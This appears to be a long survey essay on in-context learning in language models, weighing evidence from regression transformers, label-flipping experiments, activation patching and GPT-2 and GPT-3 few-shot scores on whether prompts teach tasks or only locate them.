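Both the training functions and the "new" functions in these experiments were linear. This is the main objection Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They trained transformers on linear functions and tested them on quadratic ones and on the outputs of small neural networks. Given enough demonstrations, the transformers did about as poorly as a linear model fitted to the same data. Training on more linear functions, up to a million, made no difference.

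Researchers trained one transformer on three families of functions and tested it on a fourth. It did roughly as well as a transformer trained only on whichever of the three best fit the fourth. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, a model shifts weight toward the training tasks with lower error on the demonstrations. They concluded that models select a function from the space they encountered in training and adjust it, rather than learning truly novel functions.

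Wang and colleagues say that this refutes Raventós and colleagues, but that goes too far. Ordinary linear regression also fits a straight line to a curve, and that doesn't mean it fails to learn from data. Every learning method has a range of rules it can represent. A transformer that works out 20 unfamiliar numbers from 40 examples has learned something from its prompt, even if the rule has to be linear. The experiments do establish that the transformer's range comes from training, and that adding more similar tasks does not widen it.

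Transformers trained on tasks from only part of a task space can sometimes solve tasks from the rest of it, according to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025). If the training tasks are too similar, the transformers tend to learn a specialized solution instead. The mechanism is also disputed. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* uses tests on unfamiliar data to challenge the claim that these networks implement least squares or gradient descent. If the challenge is right, the networks learn linear functions in some other way that looks like least squares on familiar data.

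So a good deal depends on how wide the range is in a real language model, and a regression network can't tell us that.

### From regression to text

A more basic objection to arguing from these networks to GPT-3 is that their training data was different. Every training sequence for Garg's network was a list of demonstrations, so the network could reduce its error only by learning from them. In effect, it was trained to do in-context learning. GPT-3 was trained on web pages, few of which are lists of demonstrations. The regression studies show that a transformer can be trained to implement a learning algorithm, but not that training it to predict web pages has this result.

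*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) offers a partial answer. In ordinary text, phrases often follow the same template as an earlier phrase nearby. For example, a sports report may give one player's name and position, then another's. Many of these parallels are just repetitions or matching punctuation, but some need knowledge or reasoning. When the researchers removed parallel structures from the training data, in-context learning suffered far more than when they removed text at random. The variety of the parallels also mattered, which is somewhat like the threshold in regression.

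Models trained on text pick up some patterns that don't depend on stored facts. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested Pythia, a family of open models, on tasks built from arbitrary patterns of tokens, and concluded that the models' success goes beyond memorization of the training text. But they did not find a general-purpose algorithm that works regardless of the task's structure or the tokens' frequency. Matching and copying a pattern is also a very modest kind of learning.

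Wang and colleagues set a harder test for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They picked 1,000 random words and sorted them into ten classes by applying a random linear rule to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The model then saw words with their classes and had to classify more. After as many as 1,000 examples, its accuracy was still near 10%, the same as guessing. It did far better when the same ten pairs repeated, so that it could look up the answer earlier in the prompt. A small transformer trained on problems of this type could solve them, so the transformer design does not make the task impossible.

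This is fair evidence that Llama-3-8B has no general procedure for fitting linear rules to its own word representations. It is weaker evidence about the kinds of new tasks people care about, because the rule used 30 of the 4,096 numbers representing each word, and a person looking at the list would see no pattern.

Their second test is closer to ordinary use. The demonstrations asked for a familiar answer spelled backwards. For antonyms, the correct response to "hot" was "dloc". Llama-3-8B tended to reverse the word in the question instead, giving "toh". The model could do both parts of the task, but it defaulted to the more common way of combining letters and words.

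Wang and colleagues mention other researchers' findings that large language models can learn various linear and nonlinear functions from lists of numbers, and can identify who wrote private messages that were not in their training text. They reply that the training text may well have contained tasks of the same kind. That is plausible, but they thereby concede much to the view that models learn from demonstrations. Even if a model has seen other authorship problems, it is still learning a stranger's style when it works out from the prompt how that person writes.

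### Hundreds of demonstrations and one grammar book

If demonstrations only locate a task, accuracy should level off after a few of them, as it did for GPT-3's Romanian translations. Accuracy that keeps improving with hundreds of demonstrations suggests that they do more than locate the task.

GPT-3's prompts were too short to test this properly. By 2024 some models could take in hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of demonstrations at a time. Performance rose on a wide range of tasks, some of them purely numerical, and was comparable to fine-tuning. The main results come from that one model. Long prompts also help in ways that have little to do with learning a rule. A prompt with more solved examples is more likely to include one that closely resembles the question, and a model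 can then do well by copying it.

The best-known test of learning from a long prompt uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), gave language models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked for translations. The researchers scored the results with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the short strings of letters that a translation shares with a human one. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

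This looks like the opposite of the French case, since almost every word of Kalamang had to come from the prompt.

Aycock and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), tested which parts of the book helped. Nearly all of the benefit came from its example sentences with their translations, and hardly any from the explanations of the grammar. A conventional translation model fine-tuned without those explanations did about as well as the LLM given the book.

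This result undermines the popular description of the test, in which a model learns a language from a grammar as a student would. It is weaker evidence against the view that models learn from demonstrations, since translated sentences are demonstrations and the vocabulary still came from the prompt. It is harder to say how much of the rest was learning, because a model that looks up each word and arranges the results into good English can get a fair score while knowing very little about Kalamang.

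### De Wynter's test of four models

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, studied this question on a much larger scale, using 1.89 million predictions from each of four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE). All four date from 2023 or 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The study starts from a standard definition in computer science: a learner has learned a task if its error stays below some limit on new examples, even when those come from a different distribution than the ones it learned from. In-context learning can count as learning under this definition, which doesn't require the learner to store what it has learned in any particular place. Experiments have to determine whether a given model meets the definition.

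De Wynter used nine artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones had an even number of zeros. In others, it checked whether a string contained "abcabb", whether one string was another in reverse, or whether a list of moves led out of a maze. The data contained as little ordinary language as possible, to make the models rely on the prompt. Prompts had between 0 and 100 examples, with or without a description of the task. De Wynter also deliberately mislabeled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task would score at most 95%.

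More examples generally helped, and the best average scores usually came with 50 to 100 examples, far more than most people mean by few-shot. The most striking gain was on a task in which the model decides whether some moves connect two parts of a path through a maze. Without a task description, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100.

Learning about mazes can't explain all of that rise. The test sets were balanced between yes and no, so random guessing would score about 50%. The models scored 9% largely because they gave answers in the wrong format, which de Wynter counted as errors. Much of the gain therefore came from identifying the right answer format, which is the sort of thing demonstrations are for on the location view. The rise from 50% to 77% is better evidence of learning.

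Another comparison gives more support to the view that models learn from demonstrations. De Wynter replaced the task description with random words and kept the examples intact. With few examples, accuracy was poor, sometimes zero, but as the number of examples grew, it approached the accuracy with a real description. The models were evidently getting what they needed from the examples. Shuffling the examples made little difference.

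Results varied widely between tasks that look equally hard in theory. The models averaged 94% on finding "abcabb" with their best prompt, and 63% on checking a route through a maze, though a very simple kind of machine can do both. On the only task with a numerical answer, the final balance in a vending machine, they averaged 16% at best, and adding examples barely changed their scores.

Some older methods did better than the language models. A small neural network scored 95% on the even-zeros task, while the language models averaged 80% with their best prompt. On reversed strings, a method that looks up the most similar known examples scored 72%, compared with 61% for the language models. These comparisons favor the older methods, which had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100.

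Accuracy fell as the test examples became less like those in the prompt. It fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, although these also gave some of the best scores on familiar data. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one", and that models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt more than the rule behind them.

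That seems a reasonable summary of the results, but the standard is demanding. The older methods also got worse on unfamiliar data in every task where de Wynter tried them except the even-zeros task, even though they had changed their parameters or stored their examples in the ordinary way. Poor performance on shifted data is common in machine learning, so it is only weak evidence that the language models had merely recognized something they had already learned.

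## Experiments that separate recognising a task from learning one

De Wynter's maze results combined the effects of learning the answer format and learning about mazes. Researchers can separate the two by putting wrong answers in the demonstrations and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If demonstrations only show which familiar task the user wants, wrong answers should do little harm, because a list of film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" looks like sentiment classification even when the marks are wrong. Wrong answers should sharply reduce performance if the model learns the task from the demonstrations.

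Researchers call the answers in such a prompt labels. In this invented prompt, the model sees four reviews with one of the columns of labels, and then has to label the fifth:

| Review | Correct | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive | positive | negative | B |
| I walked out after an hour. | negative | positive | positive | A |
| The cast is superb. | positive | negative | negative | B |
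| Dull from start to finish. | negative | negative | positive | A |
| I would happily see it again. | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A model that only recognizes the task would answer "positive" whether the labels were correct, random or flipped. With the meaningless labels it could only guess, because only the pairings show that B stands for good reviews. A model that relied entirely on the pairings would answer "positive" with the correct labels, "negative" with the flipped ones and "B" with the meaningless ones. With the random labels it could only guess.

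With two labels, random ones are right about half the time, so they hide the rule without suggesting another. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that the scoring also differs. The original answer still counts as right after random labels, but the flipped answer counts as right after flipped labels. A model that ignores the pairings will therefore do well on the random-label test and badly on the flipped-label test.

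### Random labels and the rest of the prompt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the random-label test on six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3. They used 26 datasets, including sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and question answering, and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. To save money, they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. They scored every model in two ways. The direct method compares the probability of each label given the input, and the channel method compares the probability of the input given each label.

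Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification. Using more than eight demonstrations hardly improved scores, whether the labels were correct or random.

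Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the prompt to find out where the benefit came from:

| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels in place of correct ones | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random English words in place of random labels | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, little change with the channel method |
| Unrelated text in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
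| Inputs alone, or labels alone | About as low as with no demonstrations, or lower |

The models benefited mostly from seeing the possible answers and the kind of text to expect, laid out in pairs. Min and colleagues say this supports Reynolds and McDonell's view that demonstrations locate a task. If learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, they write, the models "do not learn new tasks at test time". The models do learn under a broader definition that includes adapting to the format and the kind of input.

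They also point out that anyone with unlabelled inputs could attach random labels to them and get nearly the full few-shot score. Ordinary zero-shot prompts had therefore understated what these models could do.

But with the direct method, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and one other model did no better than guessing on many of the datasets, even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't do much harm when a model is already guessing, so these cases pull the average drop in performance toward zero. The average also hides some large drops, such as the nearly 14 points GPT-J lost with random labels on one dataset of financial news.

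### How far the effect varies

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested two open models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on 17 classification datasets, varying the share of correct labels from none to all. They fitted a separate straight line for each dataset, $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$, where $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of correct labels. The slope $\beta_1$ measures how sensitive the model is to the labels.

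The average slope was about 0.31, so accuracy falls by about 31 points when the labels go from all correct to all wrong. With two possible labels, random labelling should lower accuracy by about half that, or 15 points, which is several times the average drop in Min's study. Part of the difference comes from method. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method and measured accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues reported F1 for classification, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The slopes were lower with the channel method. They also varied widely between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815, and were lowest on tasks that the models could barely do.

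Even on one task, two similar models can give opposite answers. These are their accuracies on a standard set of film reviews:

| Model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 75.5% | 90.3% | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 70.7% |

To compare such cases, Yoo and colleagues calculate how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

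$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

For GPT-NeoX this is 3.3 divided by 13.7, or 24%, so about three quarters of the benefit remains with random labels. For GPT-J, random labels made the model perform worse than it did with no demonstrations, so the ratio is above 1 and is capped at 1. The GPT-NeoX result alone would suggest that demonstrations help the model recognise a task it already knows, whereas the GPT-J result would suggest that they teach it the task.

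When every label was wrong, however, GPT-J did not learn the reversed rule. Learning it would have pushed accuracy far below 50%. GPT-J's F1 score was 34%, about what a model gets by giving every review the same label. The wrong labels stopped GPT-J from doing a task it knew without teaching it the new one, which neither view predicts.

In the study's most dramatic result, GPT-J's accuracy on posts from a white supremacist forum fell from 80% with correct labels to 14% with wrong ones. GPT-J was evidently following how often each label appeared, which is a simpler explanation than learning. About nine in ten of the posts have the same label, so making every label wrong also makes the most common label rare. When Yoo and colleagues shuffled the correct labels among the posts, which kept the proportions but broke the pairings, accuracy rose to 88%, above the 80% with correct pairings. But label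 proportions do not explain the whole effect of wrong labels, because when Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt, the average slopes were still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

Another experiment replaced each real label with a meaningless letter, number or random word but kept the pairings between inputs and labels. The models did better than with randomly assigned labels. This is good evidence that models use the pairings, since the labels themselves gave no hint. But it shows only a little learning. If a model can already sort reviews into good and bad, it only has to learn from the prompt which letter stands for good and which for bad, which is a single yes-or-no fact.

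Studies of newer models have not settled the question. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) describes a similar experiment on two models that take audio input. Shuffling the labels did not make the models worse at answering in the right format, and the study concludes that they mostly use demonstrations to identify the format and the possible labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) still calls it "less clear" what models learn from the examples in a prompt.

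### What models pick up from labels

Accuracy can miss changes in a model's confidence in these tests. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 95% when the demonstrations are labelled correctly and 57% when they are labelled at random. Its answer is the same in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't change. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured the log probability that models assigned to the right label. It tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that would fit in the prompt.

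For the largest Llama 2 model, random labels lowered this score on all nine tasks, including drops of 0.51 on film reviews, 0.80 on news topics and 0.04 on a set of paraphrases. The score uses natural logarithms, so a drop of 0.51 divides the probability by about 1.7, as in the example above, and a drop of 0.04 lowers it by about 4%. Random labels usually lowered smaller models' scores too, on the tasks those models could do.

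Kossen and colleagues think Min's study found so little effect from random labels because it did not measure probabilities, used at most 16 demonstrations, and included only one model above 20 billion parameters, although random labels affect larger models more. The models may also have performed close to chance on some of the study's tasks.

These results show that models don't ignore the pairings, but not that they were learning the task from them. A model that can already do sentiment analysis can detect that the labels in a prompt make no sense and predict more nonsensical labels, because a list that starts with such labels is likely to continue with them. Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model might do this.

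The researchers therefore built a task that no model could have known. This was the private-message test that Wang and colleagues tried to explain away. Two of the researchers took 109 messages they had sent each other on Slack, a workplace chat service, and labelled each with its author. One reads "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?" Unlike random labels, these gave the models a pattern to find. After seeing labelled messages, all but one of the models identified who wrote other messages better than chance, and the Llama 2 models improved with more demonstrations.

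The models did worse when the prompt contradicted their training. With flipped labels, they learned to give the flipped answer more often than chance, but their predictions were less certain than with normal labels, and the gap stopped narrowing well before the prompt was full. The instruction "negative means positive and positive means negative" helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. Arbitrary letters were easier than flipped labels, and it did not matter whether A or B stood for "positive".

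The order of the demonstrations also mattered. When Kossen and colleagues showed models normal labels followed by an equal number of flipped ones, the models leaned toward the flipped rule. When the flipped labels came first, the models leaned toward the normal rule. An ideal learner that believed the rule was fixed would have weighted both halves equally.

The limit on flipped labels may apply only to those models and prompt lengths. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more demonstrations to do so than to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that even models with about a billion parameters could learn flipped labels on some tasks. This seems to conflict with the claim in the subtitle of *Semantic Anchors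 in In-Context Learning* (2025) that small models cannot flip their labels.

### Moving activations between prompts

When researchers give a model wrong labels, they change its input and can only infer the process from its output. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) intervened inside nine models of 370 million to 13 billion parameters. Kim used activation patching, the method Hendel and colleagues used to find task vectors, which involves copying some of a model's internal numbers from one prompt to another and checking whether the output changes.

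Kim's test of task type goes as follows:

1. Run the model on four demonstrations that pair names with foods.
2. At the last token, save the output of a feed-forward block in a late layer. Feed-forward blocks process each token's vector separately, after the attention heads have brought in information from other tokens.
3. Run the model on four demonstrations that pair names with sports, and put the saved output in place of the new one.
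4. Add up the probabilities of 50 food words and see whether the total has risen.

It rose in every trial. In the test of specific pairings, one prompt pairs Tim with basketball and the other pairs him with tennis. Kim copied the whole vector at the last token after a late layer, including everything earlier layers had added to it, and the model's top answer became "basketball" in 62% of trials. Kim concludes that a model uses separate mechanisms to recognize the type of task and to store the particular pairings.

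The two percentages are not comparable, because any rise in the probability of food words counts as a success in the first test, while the second requires one exact word. The routes also overlap, since the whole vector includes what the feed-forward block has written to it. The two success rates do not establish separate mechanisms. For that, one would want a change that disrupts the task type but spares the pairings, and another that does the reverse. The patch in the pairing test also comes so late, after layer 22 of 24, that it may carry the finished answer "basketball" rather than the association with Tim.

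Another of Kim's comparisons is more convincing. Saved feed-forward output from a different prompt of the same type preserved all of the benefit of demonstrations, averaged over eight models, while output from a prompt of another type preserved about 1%. Late feed-forward blocks do seem to carry the kind of answer that the prompt calls for. This is close to the set of possible labels, which Min and colleagues found to matter in the prompt.

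Kim's results are less informative about why models sometimes fail to use pairings. One small model failed in 11 of 24 test cases. Eight of the failures were answers copied from the wrong demonstration, and none was the answer the model would have given without demonstrations. Kim argues that strong prior knowledge makes pairings harder to use, but one set of results shows 83% success with strong prior knowledge and 42% with weak, and elsewhere the text reverses these figures. All of the tasks map one word to another, and none of the models is close to GPT-3 in size.

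### Two circuits in small transformers

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* offers firmer evidence of separate mechanisms, but in a much simpler setting. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. A ten-symbol chain is a table of 100 probabilities. The researchers fixed a list of chains before training and drew every training sequence from one of them.

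A network can predict the next symbol well in two ways. It can work out which chain on the list produced the sequence and look up the probabilities in its weights, which is task recognition. Or it can count how often each symbol has followed the current one in the sequence, without using the list. In the sequence A B C A B D A B C A B, C has followed B twice and D has followed it once, so the chance of C next is about two thirds. Counting also works on chains the network was not trained on, but it needs a longer sequence to be accurate.

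To see how the networks did each, the researchers recorded the vector passed along every connection between a network's components, then replaced one vector at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. The connections that mattered formed two different circuits.

In the counting circuit, the first layer marks each symbol with the one before it. The second layer finds the positions where that mark matches the current symbol and reads the symbols there. In the recognition circuit, the second layer instead averages information about all the neighboring pairs into a task vector, and a feed-forward block uses that vector and the current symbol to make a prediction.

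The number of chains in training decided which circuit formed. The network learned to recognize the chains when there were fewer than about 94, and abruptly learned to count when there were more. Between that number and roughly 7,000, an upper limit the researchers estimated by extrapolation, longer training eventually moved the network from counting to recognition. Raventós and colleagues had found that training on more tasks makes a network better at new ones. This study adds a reason why the change can be sudden: the two circuits compete, and the one that becomes useful first suppresses the other. When the researchers slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the threshold of 94 roughly doubled.

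In a simplified network that could not form the counting circuit, the recognition circuit also learned to handle unseen chains if the training was varied enough and the task vector had room for about 100 numbers. It did so by reading the new chain's statistics from the task vector. This makes the division less clear, because a task vector can also carry a rule that the network has just worked out. The experiments on language models had not ruled this out.

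Transformers can evidently contain both mechanisms, and which one they use depends on their training. The role each plays in large models is less clear. Researchers first found the matching circuit in large language models, but according to the study nobody has yet found a complete recognition circuit in one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) provides a partial answer. It identifies attention heads in large language models that specialize in either recognition or learning, and checks them by switching heads off and altering the prompts. By their account, the recognition heads move the model's internal vectors into a region that represents the task, and the learning heads turn them toward the right label within that region. A model needs both steps for an ordinary prompt, even if it learned the task well in training.

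### A matter of proportion

A prompt can locate an ability a model already has or teach it a new one, and experiments show both. GPT-NeoX kept most of its few-shot gain on film reviews when the labels were random, while Llama 2 learned to tell apart two strangers' messages, which it could only do from the labels. Whether the prompt locates or teaches a particular task depends partly on how much of the rule it has to supply. It has to supply almost nothing for reviews with ordinary labels, and one bit for reviews labelled A and B. Ten familiar categories with arbitrary names require about 22 bits, because there are 3.6 million ways to match the names to the categories. For the private messages, the prompt has to supply everything that distinguishes the two people's writing.

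What a model learns from a prompt depends on both the amount of information it has to learn and how strongly its training favors a different answer. Flipping two labels takes only one bit, as does learning A and B, but flipping was harder for the models.

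## Few-shot prompting in GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 models

OpenAI included demonstrations in GPT-2's prompts a year before GPT-3. If demonstrations helped GPT-2, or any model of its size, perform tasks better, then GPT-3 improved on an existing ability rather than introducing a new one.

### Demonstrations in GPT-2's prompts

To test GPT-2 on translation, Radford and colleagues began the prompt with pairs of sentences, English on the left of an equals sign and French on the right. The prompt ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign, and they took the first sentence GPT-2 generated next as its translation. The pairs were meant to help the model "infer that this is the desired task". For Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, they began the prompt with solved examples so that GPT-2 would pick up the dataset's short answer style. Both reasons are versions of what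 Reynolds and McDonell called task location two years later.

The paper called these tests zero-shot, but by later usage they were few-shot. GPT-2's reading comprehension test is a borderline case. The prompt contained a passage, the conversation about it so far and the next question, so prompts for later questions included several earlier questions with their answers.

GPT-2 translated poorly. It scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than a program that replaces each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several systems trained without any translated sentences but was far below the 33.5 of the best such system. Even these scores surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had tried to remove all foreign-language pages from the training data. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text,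 or one part in 4,000.

On Natural Questions, GPT-2 got 4.1% right. The smallest of the four models in the GPT-2 family, with 117 million parameters, did no better than the 1.0% scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question (who, where and so on). On the 1% of questions where GPT-2 gave its answer the highest probability, it got 63.1% right. The questions are hard for people too. Alec Radford got 14 out of 100 right under the same conditions, or 17 on a more generous count.

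These results don't show how much the demonstrations helped, because the paper gives no scores without them. For summarization, Radford and colleagues did test GPT-2 with and without a hint, the phrase "TL;DR:" after the article. They scored the summaries by their overlap with human ones. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with the hint and 15.0 without it, while three random sentences from the article scored 21.0. So GPT-2 responded to a cue about the task, but the cue only raised its score to about the same as random selection.

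### Small models with and without demonstrations

Brown and colleagues ran the missing comparison on all eight of their models, and an appendix lists every score. These are the results for the four smallest:

| Parameters | Romanian to English (BLEU), no demonstrations | One | 64 | Natural Questions, no demonstrations | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.08 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.64% | 1.72% |
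| 350 million | 2.71 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 1.75% | 4.46% |
| 760 million | 3.09 | 23.0 | 25.8 | 2.71% | 7.89% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.15 | 26.3 | 29.2 | 4.40% | 9.72% |

The model with 350 million parameters apparently could not translate Romanian at all without an example, but it scored 15.4 after seeing one translated sentence. Its knowledge of Romanian must have come from training, as with the full-size GPT-3. The trivia knowledge must have come from training too, because the sixty-four solved questions did not contain the answers to other questions, yet they more than doubled the number that each of these models got right.

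Low zero-shot scores are a poor guide to how much Romanian a model knows. Without demonstrations, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 16.3 and the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 8.3. With 64 demonstrations, the smaller model scored 33.1 and the larger one 34.8. The larger model therefore knew at least as much Romanian but had more trouble with the zero-shot prompt, which was worded as a question.

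BLOOM had similar trouble without demonstrations. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) reports that demonstrations from one pair of languages also helped it translate between another pair. Such demonstrations can supply little of the vocabulary the model needs, so they must help in some other way, perhaps by showing that the answer should be a single translated sentence.

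The smallest model's results are harder to interpret. Demonstrations lowered its Romanian score but raised its French-to-English score from 1.8 to 5.0. It may have learned too little Romanian for any prompt to elicit, or it may have learned some but be unable to use the demonstrations. The scores are consistent with both explanations. On Natural Questions it scored 1.72%, not far above the 1.0% from a baseline that gives the most common answers.

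The 1.3-billion-parameter model is the closest in size to GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion:

| Test | GPT-2 with demonstrations | GPT-3 design, 1.3 billion, no demonstrations | GPT-3 design, 1.3 billion, 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 3.1 | 31.1 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 2.2 | 21.5 |
| Natural Questions | 4.1% | 4.4% | 9.7% |

The gap in the last column doesn't necessarily show a leap in in-context learning between 2019 and 2020, because the newer model also had different training data. Brown and colleagues kept the foreign-language pages, which made up 7% of the words. They also included Wikipedia, which Radford and colleagues had removed, and they note that Natural Questions relies heavily on fine details from Wikipedia. Their prompts could be twice as long, which left room for 64 demonstrations; Radford and colleagues don't report how many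 they used. Brown and colleagues also searched among several candidate translations, while GPT-2 wrote the most likely token each time. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and the French text probably explains most of the gap in translation.

The middle column is more informative about GPT-2. Without demonstrations, the newer model scored only 3.1, even though it had almost certainly read far more French. GPT-2 scored 11.5 with demonstrations. It would very likely have scored lower without its example pairs, though the two zero-shot prompts might have differed in wording.

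*Agentic Large Language Models* repeats a common belief that in-context learning emerges only in large models, originally at around 100 billion parameters. That is wrong for translation, where the effect is plain at 350 million parameters, nearly 300 times fewer. OpenAI trained its small models alongside GPT-3, so they show that the ability doesn't require GPT-3's size, but not that it existed before GPT-3. The case that an earlier generation had it rests on GPT-2.

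### From zero to guessing on SuperGLUE

A higher score with demonstrations does not always mean that a model got better at the task. SuperGLUE is a set of eight tests of language understanding. On average, the 125-million-parameter model scored 40.6 with no demonstrations and 54.4 with one, which makes it look like a capable few-shot learner. Its accuracy on the separate tests gives a different picture:

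| Test | What the model must decide | Guessing | No demonstrations | One | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 50% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| CB | Whether a passage makes a claim true, false or neither | 33% | 0.0% | 55.4% | 42.9% |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 50% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 50% | 47.7% | 53.1% | 52.3% |
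| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 50% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 50% | 59.6% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| MultiRC | Which of several listed answers are right | Varies | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| ReCoRD | Which name is missing from a news item | Varies | 70.8% | 69.8% | 69.8% |

The guessing column assumes a random choice among the options. Always giving the more common answer can score higher on an unbalanced test, and Brown and colleagues put that score at 56% for RTE. On MultiRC, a model must judge every listed answer correctly to get credit for a question. With five listed answers, random guessing would get them all right about 3% of the time.

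All eight models, including the full-size GPT-3, scored exactly zero on WiC. Random guessing would get half the questions right, so ignorance of word meanings can't explain the score. The models presumably never wrote "yes" or "no". The sample prompts in the appendix support this. For multiple-choice tests such as school science exams, they list the right and wrong options whose probabilities the researchers compared. For WiC, they give only a target text, which suggests that the models had to write the answer themselves.

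One demonstration solved that problem by showing the models that the answer should be "yes" or "no", but it did not make them better at comparing word meanings. All eight then scored between 48.6% and 50.3%, which is what guessing gives. Brown and colleagues tried several other prompt wordings without success.

WiC and CB account for nearly all of the smallest model's improvement. SuperGLUE averages eight tests, so a 50-point gain on WiC adds 6.25 points to the overall score. CB, scored as the mean of accuracy and F1, adds another 7.2. Together they make up 13.5 of the 13.8 points gained. The model did end up above chance on CB, but the published percentages all fit a test of only 56 questions, of which it got 31 right with one demonstration and 24 with 32 demonstrations. A model that had picked up the task from one example should not get worse with more.

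The smallest model is most clearly competent on COPA and ReCoRD, and it needed no demonstrations for either. Demonstrations help it somewhat on SuperGLUE, but mostly on tests where it has no ability for them to elicit.

SuperGLUE averages have the same problem for bigger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average rose from 49.6 to 60.0 with 32 demonstrations. WiC and CB accounted for more than all of that gain, because the other six tests got slightly worse on balance. Even for the full-size GPT-3, about seven of the fifteen points gained came from WiC, where the score rose from zero to 55%. The averages are therefore weak evidence about in-context learning at any model size unless one also looks at the individual test scores.

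The smallest model's reported scores on WSC and ReCoRD are identical with one demonstration and with 32. The same is true to the last digit on about twenty tests, including LAMBADA, analogies and two-digit addition, while the larger models' scores match only occasionally. The simplest explanation is that the researchers used a single demonstration for both sets of scores, or copied scores from one set to the other. Either way, these "few-shot" scores can't show whether a model of this size benefits from more than one demonstration. The translation, trivia and word-puzzle scores do differ, so they are safer to use.

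### Removing symbols from words

Brown and colleagues made up five word puzzles that were unlikely to appear in the training data. In one, the model had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space was inserted between its letters, so "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". In another, they rotated the letters, turning "inevitably" into "lyinevitab". They used 10,000 common words and up to 100 demonstrations. Random guessing would almost never give the right answer.

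| Parameters | Symbols, no demonstrations | One | 100 | Rotated letters, no demonstrations | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.62% | 4.63% |
| 350 million | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.28% | 0.71% | 9.27% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.00% | 1.18% | 4.18% | 0.00% | 14.5% |
| 13 billion | 0.89% | 6.62% | 27.3% | 2.58% | 27.7% |
| 175 billion | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% | 3.66% | 37.9% |

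Removing symbols to recover words is the clearest case of something that GPT-3 could do from demonstrations and a small model could not. After 100 demonstrations, the smallest model recovered 11 words out of 10,000, while the full-size GPT-3 recovered about two thirds.

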